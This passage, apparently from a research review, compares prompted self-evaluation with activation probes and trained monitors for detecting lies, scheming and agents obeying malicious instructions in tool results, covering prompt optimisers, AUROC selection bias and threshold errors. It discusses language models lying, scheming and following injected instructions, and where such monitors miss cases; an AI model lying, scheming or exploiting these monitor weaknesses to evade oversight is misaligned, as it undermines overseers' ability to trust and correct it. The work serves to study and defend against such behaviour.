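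P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

In the simplest version, each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the training data determine the weights w and the constant b. In another version, each x is the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", the same ℓ as above. This version can reveal changes too small to alter the written answer. If ℓ is −6 after a truth and −4 after a lie, the written answer is "no" both times, but a classifier can learn to put a boundary at −5.

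GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?", but the trained classifier could still detect its lies from the pattern of answers. In one test, the model lied only about certain topics, and the classifier used only the questions without a clear answer. On the same questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.55 with written answers and 0.99 with log-probabilities. Log-probabilities also helped in most of the other tests.

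The classifier does not check whether the statement is true. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the classifier still gave a low probability of lying. Its score also closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in later replies. It seems to detect a tendency to keep lying, so it may miss a model that lies once and then answers honestly.

This method has another practical limit besides needing access to probabilities. Cooney and colleagues used a version with 50 questions and did not let the models reason before answering. They could not train it for models whose reasoning they could not switch off, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

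An activation probe can use a single question instead. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, append "Was your last response deceptive?" and fill in "No" as the model's answer. They then record the activations h at the last token and train a logistic classifier on them:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Because the answer is filled in as "No" every time, the probe must use differences in the activations that come from the earlier conversation, not whether the model confesses. Filling in the answer also prevents refusals and unreadable replies.

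Moustafa and colleagues credit this design to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), but Cooney and colleagues say that researchers trained the earlier probe on data without a follow-up question and then applied it to one. The difference matters because activations at the end of a question may not resemble those inside an ordinary statement. Even a probe trained on the follow-up question may still fail on new kinds of lies. Moustafa and colleagues' probe had a mean AUROC of 0.41 on four test sets when they trained it on other data, and 0.93 when they trained a new one on half of each test set. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold cannot explain the low score. The activations contained a usable signal, but the direction the first probe learned did not carry over to the test sets.

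The Did-You-Lie probe of Cooney and colleagues instead lets the model write its own answer, and its training data include the follow-up question. A reasoning model may think before it answers, but the probe does not use the activations from that reasoning. The researchers also removed cases in which an honest model said it had lied.

The question is part of the training data, so changing it produces a different detector. Cooney and colleagues trained two more versions, one with a question about whether the model had been honest and the other with a question about whether its answer was truthful. The median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for "Did you lie?" and 0.79 for each of the others. For individual models, the gaps were sometimes larger, and "Did you lie?" did not always score highest. The three versions reached 0.87, 0.73 and 0.78 on DeepSeek-V3.2, and 0.82, 0.85 and 0.88 on Qwen3.5-4B.

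These gaps could again come from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set it separately for each version and compare the versions only by balanced accuracy. They also found that correcting how the released code for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe set its threshold reduced the share of lies the probe caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. Without AUROCs for the three follow-up questions, we can't tell whether "Did you lie?" makes lies easier to separate from truths or only puts the scores in a better position relative to the threshold.

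## Searching for a better prompt, and how the search overfits

Because wording, position, context and read-out can all change a score, researchers often try several prompts on labelled data and keep the one that performs best. On average, its performance on that data overstates how good it is, because it came out best partly by luck. A separate test set gives an unbiased estimate, but only for outputs that resemble the ones in it.

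### Four templates and a development set

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used about the simplest sound procedure for choosing a prompt. The task was to decide whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning it might lead to significant harm. They wrote four prompt templates and tried them on six models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. For each model, they kept the template with the highest average AUROC on the development data, then scored it on the test data.

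The templates ask nearly the same question. They differ mainly in where the instructions stand and what form the answer takes:

| Template | Instructions | Required answer | Chosen for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | In the system prompt | A sentence starting "The given conversation is" | Llama 1B and 8B |
| Single word | In the system prompt | "high" or "low" | Llama 70B, Gemma 12B and 27B |
| Prompt at end | After the conversation | "high" or "low" | Gemma 1B |
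| Single letter | In the system prompt | "A" or "B" | No model |

McKenzie and colleagues report that no single template was best for all six models, and that the choice of template can have a large effect, especially in the smaller ones. Some of the templates they chose weren't the best on the final development data, because they had chosen them using an earlier version of the datasets.

The development data were 1,908 conversations from four sources. The 6,461 test conversations came from those four and from two more that were not used to choose the template. All the conversations came from existing collections, such as medical dialogues and attempts to provoke harmful replies, and GPT-4o labeled them. The judging models had not written any of the conversations, so the study shows how to choose a template but not how much templates matter when a model judges its own output.

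The same study compared the prompted models with activation probes trained on synthetic conversations. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 on the test data. The appendix gives two figures for the same model with a prompt, 0.929 and 0.970, both higher than the probe's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.887 and the prompted model either 0.877 or 0.916, so which did better depends on which figure is right. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best prompted or fine-tuned model caught 55%. The probes need very little extra compute, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. They also outperformed the best prompted model once the researchers added labelled development conversations to the probes' training data.

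A prompt search can miss better prompts that aren't among its candidates. All four templates here ask for an immediate answer, but Gemma-3-12B's score rose from 0.908 to 0.959 when it could reason first. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.970 to 0.928 with the same change.

### How prompt optimisers work

An automatic prompt optimiser uses a model to write more candidate prompts. It repeatedly proposes a prompt, scores it on labelled items, keeps it if it does well, then revises it and scores it again. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022) asks a model to guess instructions from examples of inputs and correct outputs, and keeps the guesses that score best. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting, 2023) shows the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. MIPROv2 (2024) generates several instructions and sets of solved examples, and uses a statistical model of past scores to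 look for the best combination.

A widely used method is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced. It divides the labelled data into a feedback set, which a model may read, and a selection set, which supplies only scores. Applied to a prompt for detecting lies, it would work like this:

1. GEPA scores the original prompt on every item in the selection set and puts it in a pool.
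2. It picks a prompt from the pool to revise.
3. It runs that prompt on a few items from the feedback set and collects the judge's reasoning, the scores and an explanation of each error, such as "you rated this statement 20, but the assistant knew it was false".
4. A model reads this material and rewrites the prompt.
5. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few items. If the average score improves, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set.
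6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

"Pareto" refers to how GEPA picks a prompt in step 2. It keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one item, drops those that another prompt matches or beats everywhere, and draws one from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on many items. If one prompt is best at spotting omissions and another at spotting lies told in a role-play, both stay available for revision even if one has the higher average. On four tasks with the model Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average test score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the current best prompt.

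GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average test score from 53.0 to 65.2 across six tasks, including mathematics and questions that require several documents. MIPROv2 raised the score to 58.7.

GEPA needs a score for each item, and AUROC doesn't provide one because it compares pairs of items. A researcher might score each item as one minus the squared error, so that a lie given a 0.2 probability of being a lie scores 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. But a prompt can improve this score without ranking lies and truths any better. A researcher who cares about ranking should therefore let the optimiser propose prompts and choose among them by AUROC on the development set.

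### Results on judge prompts

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper et al., 2026) reports the most thorough test of prompt search for a detection task. The judges read transcripts of other models' work and rated how suspicious the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers tuned the judges' prompts on two synthetic datasets of 1,000 transcripts each, then tested the prompts on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments.

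The researchers first tested 15 prompts, three they had written themselves and twelve written by language models. They then tried more intensive methods, including up to three rounds of revision by people who studied the errors and automatic search with GEPA and MIPROv2. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 0.2, scaled so that a perfect judge scores 1 and a random one scores 0.1.

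The sweep, combined with a choice among three judge models, gave test scores of 0.853 or 0.866, depending on the dataset used for tuning. Of the heavier methods, only human revision improved significantly on the sweep, and only on one of the two datasets. Some heavier methods lowered the test score. Revision did help when it started from a minimal prompt, so the methods work but soon reach a ceiling. Unrealistic tuning data doesn't seem to explain the ceiling, since a prompt tuned on 1,000 transcripts from the test environments scored only 0.81.

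Storf and colleagues compare revising a prompt to whack-a-mole. An instruction such as "be more suspicious of file deletions" fixes the cases that prompted it but also makes the judge more suspicious of everything else. For someone tuning a lie-detection prompt, this suggests starting with a dozen quite different prompts before refining any one.

Other uses have had much less data. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), an optimiser added solved examples from 20 labelled samples to a judge prompt. Agreement with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on the ten samples left over. A gain of 0.06 on ten samples could easily be chance, but the researchers then used this judge for all their remaining test questions.

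Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, repeatedly retuned prompts for judges that rate chatbot conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They tried five optimisers, including GEPA, on two judge models. Retuning could restore agreement with human ratings after the mix of conversations had changed, but no optimiser was best in every case. Each choice of prompt may also rest on very little data. The second retuning takes place after 50 conversations and uses the first 20 as its development set. One of the five optimisers compares thirteen prompts at each retuning, so in the second it compares them on at most 20 conversations.

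None of these studies used search to find a prompt for a model that judges its own output. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* comes closer, but it only compares two prompts, a default wording and one that presents the task as an audit, while keeping the model's answers fixed.

### How much the best score is inflated

Using the same labels to choose a prompt and to report how good it is biases the winning prompt's score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this happens even when no one trains a model. The size of the bias is easy to estimate.

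Suppose ten prompts all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the development set holds 50 lies and 50 truths. The measured AUROCs will scatter around 0.80, because a small set contains some unusually easy or hard items by chance. For a true AUROC of A, with m lies and n truths, the Hanley–McNeil approximation gives the standard error, the typical size of this scatter:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn) }

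where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the probability that two random lies both score above one random truth, and Q₂ the probability that one random lie scores above two random truths. Here Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64, so:

SE = √[ (0.16 + 49 × 0.027 + 49 × 0.071) / 2500 ] ≈ 0.045

The highest of k independent draws from a normal curve lies, on average, a certain number of standard deviations above the mean. Call this number e(k). For ten draws it is 1.54, so the best of ten equally good prompts will appear better than it is by:

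e(k) × SE = 1.54 × 0.045 ≈ 0.07

The researcher would report an AUROC of about 0.87 for a prompt whose true value is 0.80.

The errors are not independent in practice, because all ten prompts judge the same items. A set with many obvious lies flatters every prompt. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, we can split each error into a part that all prompts share and a part of its own:

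error of prompt i = SE × (√ρ × u + √(1 − ρ) × vᵢ)

Here u and the vᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal curve. The shared part u moves all ten scores together, so it has no influence on which prompt wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the separate parts inflate the winner's score:

expected inflation = e(k) × SE × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this is 1.54 × 0.045 × 0.71 ≈ 0.05. The table gives the inflation for other numbers of prompts on the same 100 items:

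| Prompts compared | e(k) | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

The last column may be the most realistic for small edits of a single prompt, because the scores of such edits tend to rise and fall together. Adding data reduces the inflation more reliably than trying fewer prompts. With 500 lies and 500 truths, the inflation for ten prompts at ρ = 0.5 falls to 0.015. In a preliminary study, Storf and colleagues found that the ranking of their candidate prompts settled at about 1,000 transcripts. For the four templates of McKenzie and colleagues, the formula gives an inflation of less than 0.01 if the true AUROCs are around 0.93. Their reported figures come from separate test data, so this inflation doesn't affect them.

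If the prompts really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose the true AUROCs vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation τ of 0.03. The separate parts of the errors have a standard deviation s of 0.045 × 0.71 ≈ 0.032. The expected share of the winner's lead that is genuine is:

τ² / (τ² + s²) ≈ 0.48

The best of ten prompts would then appear about 0.067 better than the average prompt, which is about twice its true advantage of about 0.032. The search is still worth doing because the true gain is positive.

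A test set removes this bias because it played no part in choosing the prompt. The test figure is still noisy, with a standard error of 0.045 for 50 lies and 50 truths. If the researcher dislikes the result, revises the prompt and runs the test again, the test set becomes a second development set.

### What survives on new data

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, measured how far such gains carry over. They ran GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of instructions, on two question-answering tasks. HotpotQA has questions that draw on several documents, and MATH-500 has mathematics problems. To see what luck alone could produce, they took the item-by-item differences between the winning and the original prompt, shifted them so that the average was zero, flipped their signs at random, and kept the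 best of as many simulated candidates as the optimiser had tried. They repeated this 20,000 times. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points out of 100:

| Optimiser and task | Items used to select | Candidates | Gain on those items | Typical gain from luck | Gain on test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
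| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 | +4.4 |

Given the numbers of candidates and items, luck would typically produce the first gain of 6.0 but rarely the second, and only the second held up. Giummarra and colleagues also offer a quick formula, meant only as a rough guide, that replaces e(k) with √(2 ln k). For ten candidates it gives 2.15 instead of 1.54, which overstates the inflation by about 40%.

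Luck may not explain every reversal. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the HotpotQA score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the items used for selection, but the test score fell by 3.2 points. Giummarra and colleagues did not repeat the simulation for this run, so we don't know how surprising this reversal is.

In other studies, prompts kept part of their gains on test data. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA raised an agent's score from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 selection tasks, a gain of 0.20. On 500 test tasks about other topics, the original prompts scored 0.702 and the optimized ones 0.781, a gain of 0.08. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the selection data and 5.2 on the test data. Three of the 12 prompts that had improved during selection did worse on the test data, each by only one example.

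Searching for a better prompt can help even when each candidate is scored on very little data. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) describes an optimiser that scores each prompt on at most 30 items. The median correlation between those scores and scores on unseen items was only 0.20, but the chosen prompt beat the average candidate on unseen items by a median of 1.7 points.

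The comparison should be between a prompt's gains over the original prompt on the selection and test data, as in these examples, not between its raw scores. *GAAPO* (2025) attributes differences between the raw scores to selection bias, but its own method scored 0.46 on the selection data and 0.60 on the test data. Selection bias inflates the selection score, so it cannot explain why the test score was higher. The test items were probably easier. Subtracting the original prompt's score on each set adjusts for such a difference in difficulty.

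Trying many candidate prompts inflates the score, but it also produces much of the real improvement. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared an optimiser that accepted every revision with one that wrote five variants at each step and kept one only if it improved the score. The second did better, but when it wrote only one variant per step, checking the score before accepting it brought no significant improvement. The benefit seems to have come more from having five chances to find a good prompt than from rejecting bad ones. The task was a set of logic puzzles, and the balance may differ on other tasks.

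### Tuned prompts on other outputs and other models

A test set drawn from the same source as the development set can show whether a prompt scored well by luck, but not whether it will work on data from other sources. *TextReg* (2026) calls it "prompt distributional overfitting" when a prompt improves on its tuning data but gets worse on related tasks. Such prompts often grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions that fit particular samples. Self-evaluation prompts can overfit in this way too.

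First, the prompt may come to describe the test setting. Storf and colleagues print a prompt that GEPA produced, with separate rules for content moderation, resource allocation, network security and recruitment. Those rules can't help with an agent that does something else. In lie detection, such a rule may be harder to notice. The model knows the answers to the trivia questions in Varied Deception, so nearly every false answer in that set is a lie. An optimiser could find that "treat any false answer to an easy question as a lie" scores very well. In ordinary use, where many false answers are honest mistakes, the same rule would constantly mislabel mistakes as lies.

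*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* searched 19 optimised prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmark and found none in 16 of them, but such a search won't catch a rule like the one above, which copies no text. A researcher has to read each instruction and judge whether someone who had never seen the dataset could have written it.

A prompt tuned on a single type of lie has a similar weakness. If every lie in the development set is a false statement of fact, a prompt that tells the judge to check each fact will score best, but the judge will miss replies that mislead by leaving something out. An overall average can hide this kind of weakness. With Kimi K2.6 as the judge, Storf and colleagues found that GEPA's prompt and the best prompt from the sweep did about equally well overall. However, GEPA's prompt scored lower in one environment (0.655 against 0.749) and higher in another (0.833 against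 0.784), although the scores in both environments were noisy.

The remedy is to hold out whole types of lie. With five types, the researcher runs the search on four, scores the best prompt on the fifth, and repeats this until each type has been left out once. The whole search must be rerun each time, because a prompt chosen using all five types has already been fitted to the one left out. The average of the five scores estimates how well the search procedure would do on a new type of lie. It doesn't estimate how well any one prompt would do, since the five searches may produce different prompts.

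Tuning a prompt on another model's outputs can miss differences that matter when a model judges its own. Khullar and colleagues' off-policy test of code ratings showed no difference between the formats. A search on that data would give no reason to avoid the follow-up and same-turn formats, although both did worse in the on-policy test. A developer who has few labelled outputs from the judging model could run a broad search on another model's outputs and keep the judging model's own for a final choice among three or four prompts.

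The same-turn format makes even this difficult, because each candidate prompt may lead the model to write different outputs. Comparing ten prompts on 100 outputs each then requires 1,000 labels instead of 100.

Finally, a prompt tuned for one model may not suit another. The templates that McKenzie and colleagues chose differed even between models of the same family. The best way to read out a model's confidence may differ too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model ranked its right answers above its wrong ones better with a confidence rating given alongside the answer (AUROC 0.956) than with P(True) (0.920), while a Claude Sonnet model did better with P(True) (0.959) than with the rating (0.937). These gaps may be chance, because there were only 99 questions per model and DeepSeek got about nine of them wrong.

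Much of a tuned prompt's benefit can carry over to another model when the task is to answer questions rather than judge answers. Agrawal and colleagues used prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3-8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The instructions mostly explained the task, which is the same for any model. A self-evaluation prompt may transfer less well if its advantage comes from how a particular model responds to "you", to a ten-point scale or to a question about its own honesty. When a developer replaces the model, it is safer to collect outputs from the new one and rerun at least the final comparison.

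## Comparing a prompt and a trained detector on equal terms

Researchers tune trained detectors much as they tune prompts. A probe's performance, for example, depends on the layer it reads, how it combines activations from many tokens (pooling), its training examples and its regularisation, a penalty that keeps its weights small. If a researcher tries hundreds of such combinations and compares the best one with the first prompt that came to mind, the result reflects the difference in tuning effort as well as the quality of the two methods.

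A fair comparison matches six conditions, or states where they differ:

| Condition | For the prompt | For the trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Worked examples, choice of wording, threshold | Fitting, choice of settings, threshold |
| Number of configurations | Wordings, formats and read-outs tried | Layers, pooling methods, penalties and training sets tried |
| Rule for choosing | Development data and measure | The same data and measure |
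| Information | Everything in the judge's context | Everything that influenced the activations |
| Computing cost | An extra request, plus any reasoning | Little if the activations are already available |
| Operating point | The false positive rate in use | The same rate |

An unequal comparison can still be informative if the disadvantaged method wins. Cooney and colleagues used their tuning set to search over layers, classifier types and other settings for their trained detectors, but they set the threshold of their prompted judge by hand. The extra tuning might therefore explain the cases where a trained detector won, but not those where the judge won.

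### With or without labels from the task

For a comparison on equal terms, either both the prompt and the trained detector may use labels from the task, or neither may. If both may, the detector learns from labelled examples, and the researcher can use the same examples to write prompts, add examples to them and choose among them. This comparison suits a developer who can label some real outputs and wants the best detector they can get from those labels.

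The second comparison suits cases where nobody can supply labels. It follows the rule Wang and colleagues set in their November 2025 study. For instance, no method could rely on knowing the cipher in the encrypted-instruction setting. They also tried not to tailor lie-detection prompts to individual settings.

Tailoring a detector to the test can make a large difference. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Wang and colleagues found a feature of the activations that represents a correct multiple-choice answer. A detector built on this feature was right every time in the setting where the user implies harmful intent. But choosing the feature requires knowing that the test is multiple-choice, and the feature is unlikely to help with lies in ordinary prose.

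Labels can influence the result even when no method trains on them. Wang and colleagues compared many techniques on the same five settings and named the best, which beat simply asking by 0.06 in average AUROC. Some of that gap may be due to luck in which technique scored highest. They did not always pick the top variant, though. Their main results use a mixture of two training sets, even though one of the two alone detected lies better. A stricter version of the rule would choose the technique on some settings and report its score on others.

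Many papers make a third comparison, in which the detector gets labeled examples and the prompt gets none. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. On new functions with the same four types of flaw, the probes had an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.77, while the same models answering yes or no to a prompt were near chance, at 0.49 to 0.52. This is evidence that labels are worth collecting, but it doesn't show whether the activations hold more information than the answers, because only the probes were trained on examples of these flaws.

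### Choosing a detector after seeing the test results

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report results under two rules for choosing a probe. Their probes learn to tell whether a model has an honest or a deceptive system prompt. Each training fact appears once under each prompt, and the model's reply is the same both times, so the probe has to pick up the effect of the instruction. The researchers wrote 57 further pairs of prompts, some of which name a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. They then tested the probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B:

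| Rule for choosing the probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default pair of prompts | 0.689 | – |
| One probe, chosen on 150 held-out samples | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen from its test results | 0.797 | +0.108 |

Suppose a self-evaluation prompt with fixed wording scored 0.75 (an invented figure) on the same datasets. It would beat the probe chosen in advance and lose to the probes chosen afterwards.

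Natarajan and colleagues describe the last row as a ceiling, but luck does not explain all of it. A probe trained on prompts about lying under pressure may really be better at detecting that kind of lie. To check, they split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked the 16 deception probes on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, and was among the top three in 67%. The choice was much less stable on some datasets than on others. These results are ranks, so they do not show how much of the 0.108 would remain. Measuring that requires the AUROC of each chosen probe on the half not used to choose it.

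Almost a third of the gain comes from one dataset, the known-facts part of MASK, where the default probe had an AUROC of 0.374 and the best probe had 0.697. Since 0.374 is below chance, reversing the default probe's scores alone would have given 0.626, though knowing to reverse them would have required labels.

A researcher can also match the probe to the type of lie without looking at any test scores. Natarajan and colleagues generated a test set for each of 16 types of deception and tried the probe with the matching description. The matching probe beat the default probe on 12 types and was among the three best probes on eight. A fair comparison with prompting would give the prompt the same advantage by naming the expected type of lie in the question.

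### A threshold that allowed too many false alarms

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research intended their 2025 probe to have a false positive rate of 1%. Correcting its threshold cut the share of lies it caught from 96% to 73.2%. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce the 96% figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the paper and its released code.

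The probe scores each token, and a reply's score is the mean of its token scores. The threshold should flag 1% of honest replies, so it should be the 99th percentile of their scores. The released code instead took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores, pooled across all honest replies.

Pooling tokens across replies can set the threshold too low. In an invented example, 97 of 100 honest replies have 200 tokens each, and none of those tokens scores above 0.3. The other three replies have five tokens each, with mean scores of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. They supply 15 of the 19,415 tokens, or less than 0.1%, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is at most 0.3. A threshold of 0.3 flags all three short replies, a false positive rate of 3%. Flagging only one honest reply in a hundred requires a threshold between 0.90 and 0.95, which misses a lie that the 0.3 threshold would catch,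 such as one that scores 0.5.

Cooney and colleagues do not say why pooling lowered the threshold in the real data. But the correction reduced detection, so the original threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of the honest replies. Running the detector on a fresh set of honest replies and counting how many it flagged would have revealed this error, which AUROC could not have shown.

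A similar problem affects comparisons between detectors. Cooney and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold by the share of ordinary replies it flagged, but used a fixed confidence cut-off for their judge. These two rules can produce different false positive rates, so a difference in balanced accuracy between the judge and a probe partly reflects where each threshold lies.

### Hundreds of probes against three prompts

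Wiryadi's main test used publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data. For each one, the probe scored the vulnerable function and its fixed version, and was correct if the vulnerable one scored higher. Random guessing would be correct half the time. The functions came from existing software projects, so the models were not judging their own output.

For each model, Wiryadi trained detectors on different layers, using four pooling methods and three strengths of regularisation, which makes twelve combinations per layer. If the search covered every layer of a 30-layer model, it included 360 configurations. Wiryadi compared the detectors with three prompts: a plain question, one with solved examples and one that asks for reasoning first. Wiryadi scored the response to each prompt in two ways, from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and from the written answer, which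 makes six configurations.

These are the shares of wins on 147 vulnerabilities, with the prompts read from the probabilities:

| Model | Probe | Best of the three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4% | 56.2% |

The comparison favors the probe in one way and the prompt in another. Wiryadi searched for the probe's settings on the training data, which may well have produced a better probe, but luck in that search cannot inflate its test score. The best prompt in the table was chosen for its score on the test data itself, so that score is probably a little too high, which makes the probe's lead more convincing.

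But three prompts are a small sample, and the probe's lead was often narrow. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it was about five of the 147 pairs. The lead over the prompt that asks for reasoning was statistically significant for only one of the five models, DeepSeek-Coder, which also failed more often than the others to give a verdict. We don't know whether trying more prompts would have closed the gap for the other four.

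The read-out mattered more than the choice of prompt. When Wiryadi used the written answer, the models gave both functions the same verdict in 72% to 97% of cases. Comparing those verdicts with the probe's continuous scores would have made the probe look far better, mostly because of the ties.

### High AUROC, few detections

Someone who reviews every alarm by hand may be able to tolerate false alarms on only 5% of honest outputs. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many this person would never use. Suppose a detector scores 8% of honest outputs higher than every lie and the other 92% lower than every lie. Its AUROC is 0.92, but keeping the false positive rate at 5% puts the threshold among the high-scoring honest outputs, so the detector catches no lies.

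Gao (2026) reports a similar real case in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A monitor reads the activations of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B just after the agent receives a tool result containing a malicious instruction, and predicts whether the agent will follow it. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore calls the test too small to support a firm conclusion.

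Two other tests gave less extreme results. Monitors that combined activations with visible information had an AUROC of 0.957 for recognising high-stakes inputs and caught 64.2% of them at the 5% threshold. For predicting refusals, their AUROC was lower, at 0.935, but they caught more at the 5% threshold, 71.9%.

The unit of counting also matters. In the agent test, each task consists of ten attempts, and Gao counts a false alarm if any safe attempt sets one off. If each of n attempts independently has a false alarm rate of p, the rate for the whole task is:

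1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false positive rate of p = 0.05 per step and n = 10 independent steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is 0.40. A prompt that judges whole conversations and a probe that raises an alarm at any suspicious step therefore have different operating points, even if both have a nominal rate of 5%.

Low false positive rates also need enough honest examples to set the threshold. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the true rate is at most α, the number m of independent honest examples must satisfy:

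m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, the formula gives 29 examples for a rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent examples, so the method set no threshold. The formula assumes that the examples resemble those met in use. In the agent test, they evidently differed too much, because thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0%.

A prompt's scores can be too coarse to match a probe's false positive rate. If a model gives 12% of truths the top score of 10, every threshold on that scale flags either at least 12% of truths or nothing, so none has a false positive rate of 5%. The researcher can use a finer-grained score or report that the prompt has no usable setting at that rate, but shouldn't compare the prompt's results at 12% with the probe's at 5%.

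### What each side can see

A probe may do better than a prompt because it uses information that the prompt leaves out. For example, if the researcher removes the system prompt from the judge's transcript, the activations that the probe reads still reflect it. Conversely, a judge that reads a long reasoning trace may have an advantage over a probe that scores only the final answer.

If the judge's input includes all the text the model read and wrote, the activations add no new information in principle. Gao states this as a formal result. Let O be all the text and A the activations that the model computes from it, so that A = f(O). Any rule h(A) can then be written as h(f(O)), which uses only the text. The best possible judge of the text therefore does at least as well as the best probe. A real prompt may still do worse than a probe, because the model makes poor use of the text when it answers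 the question.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured what access to the original activations is worth. Their monitors predict whether a model changed its answer because of a hint from the user or an instruction hidden in a tool result. Each monitor is a small set of extra weights that the researchers attach to the model after the conversation has ended, and train to answer a question about it. They trained separate monitors on the original conversation and on altered versions with much the same content. The figures below are the lowest and highest AUROC across four models:

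| What the monitor reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.64–0.80 |
| Trained on a paraphrased conversation | 0.87–0.91 |
| Trained on the exact text, quoted in one user message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Trained on the conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Trained on the original conversation | 0.96–0.98 |

Training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The third row is the quoted-transcript format, and a monitor trained on that format came close to one trained on the original computation. The original was consistently better than the best alternative, but by at most 0.014. The difference was larger for examples in which a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour.

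An experiment that compared only the first and last rows would have found a gap of 0.17 or more, and a reader might have attributed it to the activations. A researcher can separate the effect of the activations from the effect of training by adding a detector trained on quoted transcripts. If that detector matches the probe, the probe's advantage over the prompt comes from training. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors can draw on the whole conversation at every layer, so the results may differ for a simple probe on one layer.

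### Computing cost

A probe on the monitored model adds almost no computation, while the computation a prompt needs depends on its format and on whether the model writes out its reasoning. A probe on a separate reviewing model lacks this advantage, because that model has to process the text first.

Papers should report how much compute it takes to judge each output, for example in tokens, and how much the search for the best prompt or probe took. Testing 20 prompts on 100 transcripts takes 2,000 requests, while testing 20 probes can take only 100 passes, because the researcher can save the activations from each transcript and reuse them. If compute is limited, the comparison should include a prompt that asks for an immediate answer as well as one that allows reasoning, since the immediate answer uses fewer tokens and may be the realistic alternative to the probe.

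### Reporting the spread of prompts

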